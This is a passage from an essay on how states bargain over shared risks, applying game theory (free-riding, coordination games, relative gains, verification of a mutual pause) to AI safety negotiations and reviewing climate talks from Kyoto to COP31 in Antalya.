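The patients' loss is an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The deal fails under all three accounts of the common good because it reduces total welfare, endangers people's bodily safety and gives the patients no say. But it would pass Posner and Weisbach's test, because that test protects only the states that join.

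If the patients had a delegate, she could offer the three states any amount between 6 and 10 to drop the deal, and everyone would be better off. But it's distasteful to make patients pay exporters not to endanger them, and people not yet born can't pay anyone. Inviting more countries would protect more patients, but under the consensus rule each new participant could also block a good agreement.

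Markets have the same weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Heath thinks that people in markets may mostly pursue their own interests, but not where externalities would spoil the result. A similar limit seems reasonable for delegates. It would stop these three from making the deal, but only because it would require them to consider more than their own nations' interests.

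### Governments that misstate their people's interests

A delegate who faithfully represents her government's idea of the national interest can still be wrong about what benefits the nation. Suppose a government buys facial-recognition software to find its critics. The government values the deal at 3 and the supplier's country gains 2, so the delegates record a total of 5. But the buyer's people lose 5, because many of them become afraid to speak. If we count the people's loss instead of the government's gain, the total is −3.

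Rousseau thought it ridiculous to expect masters to prefer any interest to their own. Christiano's case for state consent therefore depends on states being highly representative of their people. But even representative governments make mistakes. A company can document the sales it would lose under a safety rule, while the people the rule would save often don't know that it would save them. An honest ministry may give the lost sales too much weight simply because it has better figures for them.

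States can also compensate each other in full and still leave many people worse off, because a country's total gain can include losses for some of its people. Brazil's gain of 6 might consist of 9 for its large hospitals and −3 for small clinics that can't afford the paperwork. When Brazil pays the exporter 2, the money may go to the exporter's treasury rather than to the engineers who lose their jobs.

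### Counting countries and counting people

India has about a thousand times as many people as Estonia, but each is represented by one government. Posner (2006) points out in *International Law* that one vote per state is inconsistent with democracy when some states are huge and others tiny. A country can redraw its electoral districts to make them roughly equal in population. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) observes that redrawing national borders for this purpose would be politically unfeasible.

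Suppose a rule would save every Indian $10 and cost every Estonian $10. If we count states, the split is one against one, and the consensus requirement lets Estonia block the rule. Side payments solve this fairly easily, because India could compensate every Estonian with about a thousandth of its gain.

Correcting for poverty is much harder. Suppose another rule would be worth $100 to each of ten million poor farmers and would cost a software company $2 billion. The farmers could offer at most $1 billion for the consent of the company's country, so it would refuse. But $100 may pay for a farmer's seed for the year, while the company's shareholders might hardly notice their loss. The rule could easily increase total welfare and still fail, because bargaining power depends on what people can offer rather than how much they need.

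When states vote, the result can go against the wishes of most people, even if the countries are equal in size. Imagine three countries of 100 people each. In each of the first two, 51 people support a rule, and in the third only 10 do. If each government votes with its majority, the rule passes by two to one, although 188 of the 300 people oppose it. Researchers call this the referendum paradox, and *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) cites the American presidential election of 2000 as an example. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts the chance of the paradox at 12.5 per cent for three equal districts, if every combination of local vote totals is equally likely. Real votes don't follow that assumption, but the figure suggests that the paradox is worth taking seriously. Giving some countries' votes more weight can make it rarer but, according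 to *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012), no set of weights prevents it for every possible pattern of votes.

The consensus rule would prevent this mistake, because the country with 90 opponents would object. But it also makes it more likely that one country will block a proposal most people want. If 90 people support a proposal in each of two countries and 49 support it in the third, the third country's objection defeats it, even though 229 of the 300 people want it.

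Rankings cause a separate problem. Suppose three states are choosing between licensing AI models, requiring reports of failures, and having no rule:

- France prefers licensing to reporting, and reporting to no rule.
- Japan prefers reporting to no rule, and no rule to licensing.
- Chile prefers no rule to licensing, and licensing to reporting.

In votes between two options at a time, a majority prefers licensing to reporting, reporting to no rule, and no rule to licensing, so no option beats both of the others.

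In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If such a method ranks X above Y whenever everyone does, and its ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, then it must make one participant a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

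The theorem shows that no method that uses only rankings and meets these conditions can always produce a group ranking. It doesn't show that there is no common good or that bargaining is useless. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare can avoid this limit by asking how much each option helps or harms people, as in the reporting example, but then has to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The consensus rule is a less satisfying solution. Japan objects to licensing and Chile objects to reporting, so the states end up with no rule, only because they had none to begin with.

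### Who can afford to refuse

The political scientist Arild Underdal saw that consensus gives the most reluctant state extra influence, even though it seems to treat states equally by letting any of them object. If everyone who matters has to agree, and the states consider each proposal only on its merits, they can adopt only what the least enthusiastic of them will accept. Hovi and Sprinz report that in environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus made up 79 per cent of the decision rules followed in practice, but only 47 per cent of the formal rules. So states often seek general agreement even when the formal rules don't require it.

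Underdal's law has exceptions. The British government gave way on power plants. Later in the 1980s, European talks over catalytic converters for small cars stalled until governments switched from unanimity to majority voting. And a reluctant state has a real veto only if the others need it to take part. Dozens of countries could adopt an AI safety rule without Chile, but a rule that left out the United States or China would miss many of the companies it was meant to cover.

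The state that loses least without a deal usually has the advantage. Suppose that each year without a shared warning system, accidents do 8 units of harm to an importer and 1 unit to an exporter. The exporter's delegate can truthfully say that she is willing to wait another year. The importer's delegate can't, so she will probably accept a weaker system or pay for most of it. Both countries gain from the result, but the importer gets worse terms because it is in greater danger.

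Powerful states can also make it harder for others to refuse. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, examined decades of consensus decision-making in world trade talks. He found that governments began negotiating rounds under rules that treated them as equals but concluded them by using their power. The resulting agreements were lopsided and may have left some states worse off. For example, Guzman notes that developing countries accepted strict rules on patents and other intellectual property, which most of them did not want, because they could not otherwise join the World Trade Organization. Any of them could in principle have held out, but WilmerHale's *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto.

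Once states adopt a rule, any state that prefers it can block changes if those changes require consensus. Hovi and Sprinz illustrate this with the UN's economic sanctions against Iraq. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have stopped the sanctions in 1990, but no single member could lift them later. Similarly, if states agreed to test only AI models above a certain size, and smaller models then became just as dangerous, a single government that preferred the old threshold could block an update.

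### When the sum comes out right

A bargain among national interests is likely to serve people everywhere when:

- everyone whom it seriously affects has a government at the talks;
- those governments know what their people stand to gain or lose, and say so honestly;
- winners can compensate losers, and the compensation reaches the people who lost;
- no state can force a deal through by making refusal ruinous;
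- states can change the deal when the facts change.

In some AI negotiations, a bargain among national interests could come fairly close to producing the global common good. Countries that sell AI want customers and countries that buy it want safe products, so they have plenty to trade. With medical AI, hospitals can count wrong doses, and a government can estimate what a reporting rule would cost its companies. If the talks included the main buyers, a deal on medical AI might turn out well even if no delegate considered humanity as a whole.

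The conditions seem much less likely to hold for the most serious dangers. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that people will lose control of an AI system, so delegates can't easily agree on what a country should receive for giving up a risky project. No payment can compensate the dead if the project goes wrong, and many of the people at risk may not be born yet. A few countries also have most of the leading companies and computing power. They can usually wait longer for a deal than the countries that depend on them, and they can threaten to withhold what those countries need. The technology also changes quickly, so an agreement that every participant rightly accepted one year may be inadequate the next.

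Christiano thinks that states have a moral duty to cooperate on certain aims, including international security and the prevention of environmental catastrophe, and that this duty limits their freedom to withhold consent. He also wants states to negotiate as equals, without exploiting differences in wealth or military strength. A catastrophe caused by AI would threaten international security, so the duty to cooperate seems to include preventing one. If the reporting rule were needed for that, the exporter might fairly ask Brazil and Kenya to cover its loss of 1, but it could not rightly hold out for 12.

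## Why might states that all want safe AI still fail to cooperate?

A bargain among national interests works much better when every state keeps its promises and nobody can enjoy the results without taking part. In AI safety talks, often neither condition holds. Every government might sincerely want safe AI and still do better by leaving the burden to the others. If they all reason this way, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated, which is a collective-action failure.

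### Free-riding

Suppose ten states are each deciding whether to restrain risky AI development. A state that restrains loses 4, perhaps through lost sales and slower research, but makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 to each of the ten states, including itself. If only one state restrains, it loses 4 and gains 1, a net loss of 3. If all ten restrain, each loses 4 and gains 10, a net gain of 6.

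But each state would do better still by staying out. If the other nine show restraint, the tenth gets 9 by staying out and 6 by joining them. If no other state shows restraint, it gets 0 by staying out and −3 by restraining itself. Restraint leaves a state 3 worse off whatever the others do, so ten self-interested governments end up with 0 each when they could have had 6. Economists call this free-riding, and the two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the delegates sincerely and unanimously agreed that every state ought to show restraint, their governments would still have the same incentive to stay out.

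### How much concern for foreigners is enough?

So far each government has counted only its own gains. Suppose instead that it gives each foreign state's gain a weight w, where 0 means that it doesn't care at all and 1 means that it cares as much as it does about itself. When a state restrains, it gains 1 and pays 4, and nine other states gain 1 each. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if

1 − 4 + 9w ≥ 0,

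so w must be at least one third.

This is a fairly modest requirement. A government could care three times as much about its own country as about any other and still choose restraint, whatever the others did. It also need not care about the other states equally. A government that gave a weight of one half to each of six friendly states and nothing to three rivals would also choose restraint, because those weights total 3.

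The required weight is even smaller when there are more states. If 190 states each gained 1 whenever one of them restrained itself, a weight of 3/189, or less than 2 per cent, would be enough. Cooperation is usually harder in large groups, but a little altruism has more effect in them because each sacrifice helps more people. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the related point that it would be easier to get AI companies to slow down if they took any account of the harm a disaster would do to society, and not just of their own lost profits.

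One government's concern for other countries does not commit other governments to restraint, though. If one government gives other countries' gains half the weight of its own, and the other nine give them none, it restrains itself alone and loses 3, while the others gain a total of 9. The world is better off by 6, compared with 60 if all ten showed restraint. A single delegate has even less influence, since she must first persuade her own ministers.

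### When the problem is trust

Sometimes a state has no reason to free-ride, because nobody benefits unless everybody takes part. Suppose a careless project in any one state could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state still gives up 4 by restraining itself, but it now receives 10 if all ten states do so and nothing otherwise. The table compares the two situations for a single state.

| | The other nine restrain | Nobody else restrains |
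|---|---|---|
| Free-riding: it restrains | 6 | −3 |
| Free-riding: it doesn't | 9 | 0 |
| All ten needed: it restrains | 6 | −4 |
| All ten needed: it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

When all ten states are needed, each wants to show restraint if it expects the others to, and will save its money if it expects that they won't. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts.

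A self-interested state will restrain itself if it thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that all the others will, since 40 per cent of 10 is 4. With one partner, that doesn't take much trust. With nine partners who decide independently, it has to think each is about 90 per cent likely to restrain itself. Concern for foreigners would make the state more willing to restrain itself. If it gave their benefits a third of the weight of its own, it would count benefits of 40 rather than 10, and a 10 per cent chance would be enough. But if it is sure that somebody will cheat, restraint isn't sensible however much it cares about foreigners, because restraining itself would help nobody.

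### What repeated dealings can do

Liberal institutionalists would object that states rarely deal with each other only once. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the American political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane attributed much of the variation in cooperation to how far states' interests coincide, how many states are involved, and the "shadow of the future", meaning how much states expect to gain or lose from one another later. They also stressed that states deal with many issues at once and that institutions can help reciprocity work.

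Suppose our ten states face the free-riding problem every year. They agree to restrain themselves until one of them cheats, after which none will restrain itself again. A cheater gets 9 instead of 6 in the year it cheats, but loses 6 in every later year. If a state cares about each year at least a third as much as the year before, cheating won't leave it better off.

Reciprocity works only if states can recognise a defection, as Oye (1985) pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. If the others took five years to notice, the cheater would collect 9 in each of those years, and a state would have to care about each year about 80 per cent as much as the year before to stay honest. Better monitoring can therefore help states cooperate even when they care less about the future.

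Reputation and linked issues help in a similar way. Other states may be unwilling to sign trade or defence agreements with a government that breaks an AI agreement. Restraint leaves a state only 3 worse off in any year, so a state that expects to lose more than 3 elsewhere by breaking the agreement does better by keeping it, even if the AI question never comes up again.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

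In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett found a weakness in this argument. States can easily threaten to abandon restraint for good, but carrying out the threat would hurt everyone. Barrett argued that delegates who can meet to make an agreement can also renegotiate it, so a threat is credible only if the states that must carry it out would not rather forgive the cheater.

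A milder punishment than ending cooperation for good is to make the cheater restrain itself for a while when the others do not. With ten states, the other nine get 1 each during the punishment, but could get 6 each by forgiving the cheater and resuming cooperation. They will probably forgive it, and every potential cheater knows this. With five states, full cooperation gives each state only 5 − 4 = 1, which is what the other four get during the punishment. The threat is therefore credible, because they lose nothing by carrying it out.

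Perhaps states keep their promises out of respect for international law, without any threats. Barrett considered this too, and it makes no difference to the answer here, because the law does not oblige a state to sign in the first place. Suppose that states first decide whether to join a treaty, and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. With our figures, exactly five states join:

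- If a sixth joined, it would go from getting 5 for free to getting 6 − 4 = 2, so it stays out.
- If one of the five left, the other four would get 4 − 4 = 0 from restraint and would have no reason to continue. The one that left would get 0 instead of 1, so it stays in.

Members gain 1 each and outsiders gain 5 each. The total is 30, half of what the ten states could have had.

Now suppose that restraint costs 9 instead of 4. All ten states would join, because if any left, the other nine would have no reason to continue. But each would gain only 10 − 9 = 1, for a total of 10. In Barrett's model, nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. Barrett (1994) had already reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about environmental treaties among many countries. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* says that small groups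 can sometimes gain a great deal, and cites the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success.

Other economists are less gloomy. Karp and Simon (2012) found that the result depends on the examples earlier researchers chose, and that under other conditions a large group can hold together even when there is a lot to gain. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, let members cooperate partially and found that a treaty could then start small and grow. They also found a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

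States can also change the payoffs. In the ten-state example, joining always leaves a state 3 worse off than staying out, unless its departure would bring down the treaty. If the members restricted trade with outsiders, as the ozone treaty does, and this left each outsider more than 3 worse off, every state would join. The members would have to be able to bear the effects of the restrictions themselves, or nobody would believe this threat either.

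Barrett's model applies to benefits that nobody can be excluded from, such as a lower risk of an engineered pandemic. A rule on reporting failures in medical AI is different because members could withhold warnings from other states. That would give those states a good reason to join, but until they did, their patients would miss warnings that members could easily have shared, which is hard to reconcile with serving people everywhere.

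### When a rival gains more

Realists have another worry. A government may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits a rival more, and the rival could use the difference against it later. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, made this case against the liberal institutionalists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He put it as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is how much the state values the deal, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If a state would gain 3 from a deal and its rival would gain 5, the gap is 2 and the state values the deal at 3 − 2k. That value is 3 when k is 0 and 1 when k is 1. When k exceeds 1.5, the value is negative and the state refuses the deal, although it would have gained 3.

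Grieco's formula in effect gives foreigners a negative weight. When k is 1.5, a state in effect subtracts 0.6 from its own gain for every 1 its rival gains. Taken literally, the formula can also make states absurdly spiteful. A state with a k of 2 would choose to lose 1 to make its rival lose 5. The formula is more plausible for deals in which the rival gains more than the state does.

Repeating the deal doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since a gap of 2 every year adds up to 20 in ten years. Linking the deal to other negotiations works better. If k is 2, the first state refuses the original deal, but it would accept if its rival conceded slightly more than 0.2 in another negotiation, because each concession both raises the first state's gain and narrows the gap.

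Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced a state's sensitivity to gaps to the constraints it faces rather than to its preferences. On this view, k should be high when a rival could turn its gains into a successful attack and low when it couldn't. Another critic, Duncan Snidal, argued that relative gains matter much less when there are many states, since a state that refuses a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. If Snidal was right, an AI agreement between two great powers would suffer less from free-riding than a global treaty but more from concerns about relative gains.

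*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. A country that pauses to work on safety while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both reduce their safety work to the minimum. If both pause and each gives up one unit of capability, each country's security falls by 1 and rises by the rivalry coefficient. Their security is therefore unchanged if the coefficient is 1 and increases if it is higher. A government that fears its rival may have good reason to join a mutual pause, even though it has a strong reason not to pause alone.

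### Which game does the AI race resemble?

Many later models of the AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. A disaster becomes more likely when the teams are more hostile to each other or know more about each other's progress. The model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than complete defeat. This rules out much of what people now fear, and newer models drop the assumption.

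*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If both countries are cautious, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 70 per cent, which increases its expected payoff by 1.6 (20 per cent of the difference of 8). But accelerating also creates a risk of catastrophe that both countries share.

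If each country counts this risk as a loss of 1, it does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If each counts it as a loss of 2, it prefers caution as long as the other is cautious, and the race is a coordination game. Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. This is partly because the researchers assumed that one reckless country creates as much risk as two, and they acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game.

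Whether the race is a coordination game therefore depends on how leaders compare winning with losing control of AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a threshold. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to make the race a coordination game. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent chance is enough. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing.

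The fear of losing still matters, because it affects how much the two sides have to trust each other. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 per cent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the same model implies that a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad, that threshold rises to about 62 per cent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes the race as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the assumptions that tempt the United States to race, such as that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous.

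Governments also have to share the fear of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one government puts the chance of doom at 5 per cent while the other puts it at 20 per cent, the first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer to pause but will race too, because it can see that its rival won't stop. A commenter on the forum post also raised the possibility that some leaders hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death. Such a leader might accept a gamble that would be terrible for almost everyone he represents.

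Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, take account of who is ahead. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control if the racer wins, and a safe victory is worth 1. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give the following results:

- If losing control costs less than about 1.6, both race.
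- If it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9, both race or both pause, depending on trust.
- If it costs more than about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

The results change if one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both sides raced, and losing control carries a penalty of 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races because racing is its best chance to overtake. More trust wouldn't solve this, because the laggard would race even if the leader trusted it completely. The laggard would need a different reason to stop, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Delegates can use this finding because states can agree to share benefits before anyone has won.

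Roussel and colleagues also think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control. They cite expert warnings, American polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are decent evidence of growing concern but much weaker evidence of what the American or Chinese government would give up.

Even real concern about safety may not lead to cooperation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances steadily. When the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, they race. When it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and endless racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are stable, so two companies that would each prefer to slow down may keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States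 and China.

Cooperation on the most dangerous AI systems seems better described as a coordination game, provided that both governments take the risk of losing control seriously. Cooperation on ordinary AI harms looks more like a free-rider problem, because a country can profit from careless exports without endangering itself much.

### How much the small number of leaders helps

Only a few states can build the most advanced AI, which should make cooperation easier. If there are only two, each has to trust just one other, and in Barrett's model two states can always sustain full cooperation. But they may also be rivals who worry about any lead the other gains, and an agreement between them would give nobody else a say.

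The number may not stay small, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were probably far from the frontier, but a long pause would give them time to get closer.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain when the race ends as soon as one country wins, because the threat of later retaliation is weaker. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that choose again in each round until one of them builds the technology. When success in any given round is unlikely and caution gives better results in the meantime, the threat of retaliation can keep both sides cautious. As success becomes more likely, the threat weakens because fewer rounds are likely to remain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General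 Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the same research organisation, gives slightly more reason for hope, because adding risks that accumulate over time to its model could create conditions for cooperation.

### What inspectors would have to do

Verification reduces the temptation to cheat and builds trust by letting an honest state prove that it is honest. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much verification a pause between two countries would need. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the cheater's average payoff to about 2.5, which is what the country would get by pausing. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country,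 because that is how much more each gets from pausing together than from racing.

Monitoring gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep acquiring computing power, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start, but less than 6 after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find violations sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to about 32 months, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed themselves to the same safety research, the pause could last about 25 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts, but the growing difficulty of monitoring seems to be a real problem.

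Cooperation is harder between close competitors. A country that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that when companies can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain if the risk is in a middle range.

Fear of losing control can even undermine an agreement. Gan also considers a much higher risk, an 80 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let its rival cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. Barrett found the same difficulty with ten states, where punishing a cheater hurt the other states too much.

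Better technology might make inspection cheaper. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building verification into AI chips, and judges agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning. By that test, an agreement based on verification would probably be fairly stable as long as nobody can compromise the mechanism, because a defector would struggle to build a large lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that limited forms of verification, agreed in advance, are unlikely to raise the risk of military escalation. Gan's costs leave out one serious objection, that inspectors may learn secrets that make the inspected country less secure.

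A delegate may make restraint less risky for another government, even though she can't make it care about foreigners. If her government would pause if its rival did, she can offer inspections early, find out what the other side fears its inspectors would miss, and report this home accurately. She will also need domestic approval to let foreign inspectors in. But if her government intends to cheat, the offer would be deceptive, and she would do more harm if she were good at winning trust.

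## What do three decades of climate talks show?

Climate diplomacy is a long-running test of how national delegates handle a danger that threatens everyone. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and since 1995 its members have met almost every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. At the first COP they could not agree on a voting rule, partly because oil exporters opposed majority voting. They have worked under draft rules of procedure ever since and take decisions by consensus by default.

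### Kyoto and a vote in Washington

The US Senate came out against the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding targets, five months before delegates finished writing it. In July 1997 senators voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. It opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. But governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the new treaty would give developing countries no new commitments. Everybody knew that the two positions were incompatible or, in Putnam's terms, that the win-sets did not overlap.

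The delegates made a deal anyway. In December, Vice President Al Gore flew to Kyoto and told the American team to be more flexible, and the team accepted a 7 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Other governments had accepted emissions trading, which many Europeans disliked, largely to keep the United States in, and they did not get American participation in return.

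The senators had a point about developing countries, since China overtook the United States as the largest emitter within about a decade. But rich countries had produced most of the carbon dioxide people had already emitted, so developing countries also had a fair argument. An American delegate who wanted to serve humanity could probably have done more good by talking to senators in the years before Kyoto than by being generous in the final week of the talks.

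### From Copenhagen to Paris

In December 2009 more than a hundred national leaders went to Copenhagen to agree on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol. With the official talks stuck, President Obama settled the main points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The resulting accord set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C, let countries list their own pledges, and promised poorer countries $100 billion a year by 2020. But when the chair asked the full conference to adopt it, delegates from Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few other countries refused, so the conference only "took note" of it.

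A handful of leaders can reach a deal faster than 190 delegations, but the people they leave out may have good reasons to object. Tuvalu's highest ground, for example, is less than five metres above sea level, and its government did not think the country could survive 2°C of warming.

A year later in Cancún, the Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, adopted much the same package over Bolivia's objection and ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity. So consensus is a little looser than it sounds, at least when a single small country objects. But when the chair in Doha overruled Russia in 2012, Russian delegates responded by holding up part of the next session for two weeks.

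The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept Copenhagen's national pledges and gave up on binding targets. Each government sets its own target and updates its plan every five years. EconoTimes' *UNEP Says the World Can No Longer Avoid a 1.5°C Warming Overshoot* (2026) explains that the agreement relies on transparency and international pressure, and does not compel any government to meet its target. This solved the Kyoto problem almost by definition, because governments can choose targets that their domestic politics will accept.

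Even so, the Senate nearly became an obstacle again. On the last afternoon, American lawyers noticed that a sentence about rich countries' targets in the final text said "shall" where they had expected "should". "Shall" would have created a legal duty and probably required the Senate's consent. The French hosts changed the word and treated the change as a technical correction.

Treaties with many members tend to require little of them, and the Paris Agreement was also easy to leave. The United States has left it twice, in 2020 and in 2026.

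### Belém and Antalya

COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, ended with a decision subtitled "Uniting humanity in a global mobilization against climate change", according to C2ES (2026), an American climate policy centre. But countries were divided over fossil fuels. More than 80 reportedly wanted a roadmap for phasing them out, according to Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30*. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* lists Saudi Arabia and Russia among the states that treated the roadmap as a red line, and it disappeared from the text. Delegates did agree on a goal of tripling adaptation finance, and WRI, an environmental research institute, reported that Brazil would pursue the roadmap outside the formal talks. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, in an analysis quoted by its publisher IISD, linked the increasingly bad-tempered atmosphere to a wider emphasis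 on national sovereignty and "domestic red lines".

A year later, Turkey and Australia jointly presided over COP31 in Antalya. Nobody expected a breakthrough, but *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'* (Winters and Bittle, 2026) reports that participants hoped at least to keep up the momentum on clean energy. The presidency also wanted a "cover decision", a political statement to accompany the detailed negotiations, which it named the Antalya Pact. The talks ran two days past their deadline and ended on 22 November without the pact.

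Das (2026) reports in *COP31 ends with no major deal* that the final draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and aimed to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35 per cent by 2035. It also called for a huge expansion of carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from chimneys before it reaches the air. It did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, although governments had agreed to do so at COP28 in 2023.

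Delegates also adopted quite a few other decisions. *COP31* (2026), an in-depth report by the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief, mentions decisions on support for countries struck by climate disasters and on a mechanism for "just transitions", meant to make the move to clean energy fair to workers. It describes these outcomes as fairly limited or procedural. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also list decisions on the Adaptation Fund, national adaptation plans and a work programme on climate finance, as well as seven on technology.

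Governments did not agree on their work programme for cutting emissions, on guidance about what national pledges should contain, or on how to handle the side effects of climate policy. They also did not agree on how the talks should make decisions, which itself had to be settled by consensus. So delegates made more progress on helping people adapt to climate change than on limiting it.

### Who sank the pact?

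Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union. They write for Third World Network, a research and campaigning group that usually sides with developing countries in these talks. By their account, much of which comes from unnamed sources, many developing countries were ready to adopt the pact despite serious complaints about money. The EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and claimed that 130 countries supported it. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the groups that did not support a fossil-fuel roadmap together include more than 100 developing countries.

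European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) instead blames the missing language on a group of oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia, and says more than 130 parties refused to adopt the weakened text. The European Parliament's research service is hardly neutral about the EU either, and its figure seems to be wrong. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) reports that "at least 32" countries rejected the text, and the EU alone has 27 members. Jen Iris Allan, who watched from the hall, explains in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that about 130 countries had backed a letter asking for the COP28 commitment to appear in the outcome, and that journalists misreported the signatories as countries blocking the text.

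These accounts can be reconciled. The oil exporters vetoed a pact that mentioned fossil fuels, and the EU and its allies vetoed one that left them out. Because the talks required consensus, either side could block a pact, and none was adopted.

How much blame the EU deserves depends on what it was asking for. If it wanted governments to repeat a promise they had all made in 2023, the exporters were backing out of an agreement. If it insisted on the roadmap, as Third World Network's sources say, it was asking for something other countries had already refused in Belém. The letter supports the first interpretation, but the EU may well have asked for different things in different meetings.

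Many developing countries thought the argument about fossil fuels missed the point. Ghana's environment minister, Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, speaking for the 54-member African Group, complained that the pact promised to triple adaptation finance by 2035 without stating a baseline, and that it left out an earlier proposal for at least $120 billion a year. The chair cut her off after about a minute to finish his own introduction, and later apologised. Allan reports that while the Arab Group was speaking, the EU's delegation walked out to talk to the cameras.

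Earlier in the session, Ireland's Darragh O'Brien had rejected the pact on behalf of the EU in moral terms, which Allan took to mean that accepting it would wrong future generations. O'Brien may have been right, but each camp thought humanity needed something that others would mostly pay for. The EU imports most of its oil and gas, so it would lose much less than Saudi Arabia from a promise to stop using them. African governments would receive adaptation money that European governments would have to pay. Norway is a partial exception, since it exports a lot of oil and gas and still objected to a pact that left them out.

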